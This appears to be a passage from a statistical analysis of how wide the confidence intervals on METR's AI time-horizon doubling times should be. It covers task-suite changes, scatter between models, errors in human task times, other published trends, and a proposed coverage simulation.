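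The change of task suite was close to a real repetition of the study. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell by 21%, from 165 to 131 days.

That change is larger than one would expect from the old interval, even though 131 days is just inside it. The old and new suites share 155 tasks, so their results should agree more closely than those of two independent suites. If the slope behaved like a simple average over tasks, the changes to the suite would typically move the doubling time by about 8%, or by 12% if the revised tasks count as new. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The two trends also use slightly different sets of AI models. A bootstrap allows for neither difference, since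 it treats the existing suite as a random sample from one fixed population of tasks.

For AI models released since 2024, METR also estimates a doubling time of 109 days on the old suite and 89 days on the new one. It gives no intervals for these estimates, which use fewer AI models over a shorter period.

### The scatter that the interval leaves out

Even with unlimited tasks, some AI models would still be better or worse than the trend for their release date, and the headline interval does not account for this variation.

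R² and the number of points give a rough idea of its size. Six AI models in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 table each had a longer horizon than the ones before:

| AI model | Months since March 2023 | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 | 60 |
| o3 | 25 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 320 |

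A least-squares line through these six AI models gives a doubling time of 136 days, close to METR's 131, with an R² of 0.96 and a residual standard deviation of 0.67 doublings. The t interval for the doubling time is wide because there are so few points, running from 105 to 191 days. With eleven models and the same R², the margin of error would be about 15% of the slope.

The table below shows what different values of R² would mean for METR's doubling time of 131 days, which is based on 11 AI models. The last column combines the scatter with the task noise in METR's interval by adding the squares of the two margins on a logarithmic scale.

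| R² of the trend | Interval from scatter alone (days) | Scatter and task noise together (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 105 to 175 | 95 to 181 |
| 0.96 | 113 to 155 | 101 to 169 |
| 0.98 | 118 to 147 | 104 to 165 |

With an R² of 0.96, the interval widens from METR's 107–161 days to 101–169 days. Task noise is the larger of the two sources of uncertainty. This agrees with METR's own analysis, in which Kwa and colleagues (2025) resampled AI models separately and found that most of the uncertainty came from tasks and attempts.

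The combined intervals count some noise twice, which tends to make them too wide, because the scatter around the line already includes part of the task noise. The task errors of the six AI models have an average variance of about 0.25, and the variance around the line is 0.44, so tasks could account for up to 56% of the scatter. The true share is smaller because shared errors tilt the line without adding scatter. Dependence between AI models tends to make the intervals too narrow, because eleven related models provide less information than eleven independent ones.

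If none of the scatter comes from tasks, METR's bootstrap standard error is 84% of the correct size, and the 95% interval contains the underlying slope about 90% of the time. If half of the scatter comes from tasks, coverage is about 92%. Both coverage estimates assume normal errors, a straight underlying trend and an interval that accounts correctly for task noise.

Whether to include the scatter depends on the question. METR's method, which leaves it out, is right for describing how fast this particular set of AI models improved at software tasks. A forecast needs the scatter even if the list of leading models were complete, because future releases will have new deviations from the trend. METR also warns that its measurements are not a full record of the most capable AI models, and names Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those it had not reported. Measuring different releases would have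 given a slightly different line.

### Correcting intervals that resample AI models

The original criticism does apply when an analyst resamples AI models, or the residuals around the line, and reports percentiles. For raw residuals, the slope interval should be longer by the factor

t / (1.96 × √((n − 2)/n))

where t is the t interval's multiplier.

| AI models on the trend | Multiply the slope margin by |
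|---|---|
| 6 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.32 |
| 11 | 1.28 |
| 15 | 1.18 |
| 20 | 1.13 |

The factor applies to the slope, so the analyst must first convert doubling times to slopes. Suppose a trend through 11 AI models has a doubling time of 130 days and a percentile interval of 115 to 150 days. In doublings per year, the estimate is 2.81 and the interval is 2.44 to 3.18. Multiplying the distance from the estimate to each endpoint by 1.28 widens the interval to 2.33 to 3.28, or 111 to 157 days. For case resampling, the factor is only a rough guide.

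Applying the factor to METR's headline interval would be a mistake, because the factor depends only on the number of AI models, not on how far they lie from the line. The result, 102 to 172 days, nearly matches the combined interval for an R² of 0.96, but only by coincidence. The factor would be too small if R² were 0.90 and too large if it were 0.98.

### Other published trends

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a different machine-learning benchmark. It fits a line to 10 AI models that each set a new record and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months. A language model predicted the human working times, and the error bars on each horizon come from resampling tasks.

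A line fitted to GPT-4 and the seven most recent record holders, from o1-preview in September 2024 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, has a doubling time of 5.1 months, with a t interval of 4.4 to 6.1 months and an R² of 0.98. The published interval is therefore at least as wide as the scatter alone would justify. Much of that scatter comes from one AI model, o1-preview, which lies 0.74 doublings above the line and accounts for three quarters of the sum of squared residuals.

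The interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months may be too narrow, depending on how it was calculated. If it covers only task noise, adding the scatter around the trend widens it to about 3.7 to 6.3 months. If it comes from the percentiles of resampled residuals, correcting for the small sample of 10 AI models widens it to 3.6 to 6.2 months. The two corrections happen to give similar intervals here, so a reader who doesn't know which method was used can use either.

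The website *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* replaces METR's success curve with one that can take any shape as long as it never rises as tasks get longer. For a measure based on the whole curve, it reports a doubling time of about 130 days across 18 AI models, with an R² of 0.921. By the R² formula, the slope has a margin of about 16% from scatter alone, which gives an interval of 113 to 154 days for the doubling time. This interval is not much narrower than METR's, which comes from a different source of error.

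The site also reports a doubling time of 111 to 121 days for the 80% horizon, the length of tasks that an AI model completes 80% of the time. In METR's fits, agreement between the 50% and 80% trends only weakly confirms them, because both horizons come from the same success curve, which has only two adjustable numbers (METR, 2026). Improving on very hard tasks can even lower an AI model's 80% horizon, because it makes the fitted curve flatter.

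Agreement between separate benchmarks is better evidence, but mainly that the pace doesn't depend on the choice of tasks. METR's trend since 2023 has a doubling time of 131 days and the WeirdML trend has one of about 146 days, using different tasks and different ways of estimating human time. An unusual choice of tasks is therefore less likely to have produced the pace. But both trends include many of the same AI models, such as versions of GPT-4 and GPT-5. If several recent releases happened to be unusually strong for their dates, both trends would be too steep. Averaging ten such trends would reduce the noise from tasks but leave most of the scatter between AI models.

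### Lopsided intervals

The shape of a published interval gives some evidence of how the analyst calculated it. An inverted t interval is symmetric in the slope, and a delta-method interval is symmetric in days or in logarithms. The last three columns show the distance from the estimate to the faster-growth end of each interval, divided by the distance to the slower-growth end, so 1.0 means the interval is symmetric on that scale.

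| Trend | Doubling time and 95% interval | In days or months | In logarithms | In slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025, earlier version | 212 days (171 to 249) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| METR, 2025, later version | 207 days (166 to 240) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Time Horizon 1.0, all years | 196 days (162 to 223) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Time Horizon 1.0, since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
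| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| WeirdML | 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

None of the six intervals is symmetric in the slope, so none is an inverted t interval. METR's two intervals for the trend since 2023 are almost exactly symmetric on a log scale, and the WeirdML interval is symmetric in the doubling time in months. METR's long-run intervals extend further on the fast-growth side than on the slow-growth side on every scale.

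The likely cause in METR's case is the shortage of long tasks. On the old suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the lower bound is a factor of 2.6 below the estimate and the upper bound a factor of 4.4 above it. Resamples that greatly raise the latest horizons produce steep slopes, and no resamples produce slopes equally far below the estimate. For the trend since 2023, this skew happens to cancel the opposite skew introduced by taking the reciprocal of the slope to get a doubling time, which leaves the interval symmetric in logarithms.

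For task noise, the interval should probably extend further towards fast growth than towards slow growth. If the true slope were steeper, the newest AI models would be nearer the top of the suite, where measurements are noisier, so the estimate could easily be well below the true slope. As with the mean of skewed data, the percentile interval extends further in the right direction, while the basic interval extends further in the wrong one, towards slow growth.

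The scatter among AI models adds uncertainty about equally on both sides of the slope, which moves the slow end of the doubling-time interval further than the fast end. The upper limit of 161 days, if used as a bound on how slow progress might be, therefore needs more margin than the lower limit of 107 days.

### Errors in the human task times

METR's bootstrap treats the human time for each task as known. METR averages the times of successful human attempts, which ignores failed attempts and the uncertainty of averaging only a few people. For tasks that no human completed, it uses a rough estimate. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through to the horizons and the doubling times.

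The intervals for individual horizons became 14% wider, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that makes every human time too short by the same factor lowers every point on the logarithmic chart by the same amount and does not change the slope. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

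Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, depending on the AI model. This variation could also change the slope. The difference between a 28% and a 47% increase is 0.2 doublings, so even if the earliest model had the smallest increase and the latest had the largest, the slope since 2023 would change by only about 3%.

The reanalysis couldn't test for one possible error that would affect the slope. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks are too short relative to those for easy tasks, and the true trend is steeper than METR's line. If the times are right for four-minute tasks but too short by a factor of 1.5 for five-hour tasks, correcting them would raise the latest horizons by almost 0.6 doublings and the slope since 2023 by roughly 8%. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

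### Errors in the shape of the trend

A deeper problem is that human time may not be an even scale of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The fitted difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

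The measured horizon has doubled 6.5 times since 2023, from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. Nearly half of those doublings (3.1) were below 30 minutes, where a longer horizon required little improvement in ability. This may partly explain the jump in the six-model table, where the horizon stays at about 3.5 minutes through 2023 and is 17 times as long by February 2025. The doubling time in human task time is still calculated correctly, but there is less reason to expect the same pace to continue above 30 minutes.

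Resampling tasks doesn't reveal this problem, because the flat stretch appears in almost every resample. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, especially as METR and others add longer tasks.

The choice of trend curve is also uncertain. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and finds that all four fit about equally well but give very different forecasts. An interval for the slope of a straight line doesn't account for uncertainty about which curve is right, so a forecast based on the ends of METR's interval covers only part of the plausible range.

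Smaller changes to the analysis have affected the results less. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. METR (2026) reported that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. If the horizons of only the last two of the six AI models in the table fell by 20%, the slope would fall by 4% and the doubling time would rise by about five days. METR also noted that the results become more sensitive to such choices as AI models' horizons approach the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

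### Longer tasks and shorter intervals

METR updated its measurements again in November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite. METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that AI models did worse on tasks that require judgment.

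More long tasks should reduce the task noise at the top of the trend, but they don't reduce the real differences between AI models. A bootstrap over tasks leaves out those differences, so as a task suite improves, the interval gets shorter and covers the underlying slope less often. The loss of coverage is moderate while task noise dominates and much larger once it doesn't. If new tasks halved the task noise in the trend since 2023 and the scatter of AI models stayed the same, coverage would fall from about 90% to 77%. If half of the original scatter came from tasks and shrank with the task noise, coverage would fall from 92% to about 85%.

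Bootstrapping a task suite also assumes that a new suite would contain the same mix of tasks that a computer can check and open-ended tasks that need judgment. METR chooses that mix, and the doubling time depends on it if AI models improve faster on the checkable tasks.

### Simulating the coverage of an AI trend

No published simulation seems to measure how often intervals for an AI capability trend contain the true doubling time. The estimates of 90% and 92% above rest on normal approximations, and a simulation could replace them. It would need to generate both AI models and tasks, because simulating only one kind of error would favour the interval designed for that kind.

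1. Fix the release dates at those of the real trend, and choose a true slope, such as 0.23 doublings per month for METR's trend since 2023.
2. Give each AI model a true horizon on the trend line plus a random deviation. To imitate dependence, give AI models from the same developer part of their deviation in common.
3. Create a task suite with the same human times and family sizes as the real one. Give each family and each task a random extra difficulty that is the same for all AI models, and add a smaller random part that differs between them.
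4. Simulate six attempts by each AI model at each task, with a chance of success that depends on the gap between the AI model's ability and the task's difficulty.
5. Estimate the horizons and the trend line as METR does, and calculate the intervals to be compared. These should include the hierarchical bootstrap and the ordinary t interval.
6. Record whether each interval contains the true slope and, if not, on which side it misses. Also record whether it contains the slope of the best line through the AI models' true horizons.
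7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 about 2,000 times, which measures a coverage of 90% with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

METR's interval is designed for the second comparison in step 6, so the hierarchical bootstrap could pass that one and still fall short on the first. An analyst can adjust the size of the random parts until the simulated horizons have intervals about as wide as the published ones and the simulated trends have about the same R² as the published trend. Several settings will match, and the analyst should report coverage for all of them, since eleven AI models are too few to determine how much of their scatter comes from tasks.

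With 1,000 bootstrap draws and 11 AI models, the simulation has to fit about 22 million success curves. At a millisecond each, that takes roughly six hours on one processor.

A much simpler version, without tasks, is enough to check an interval that resamples residuals, but the dates still matter. The release months for GPT-4 and the seven recent WeirdML record holders are 0, 15, 22, 24, 26, 29, 30 and 32. GPT-4 alone accounts for 65% of the sum of squared distances from the average date and has a leverage of 0.77, so its residual is typically less than half as large as its error. With normal errors, a percentile interval from raw residuals would cover the true slope about 86% of the time on these dates. Skewed errors would also make the interval miss more often on one side than the other, because the estimated slope would have 0.46 times the skewness of the errors, in the opposite direction.
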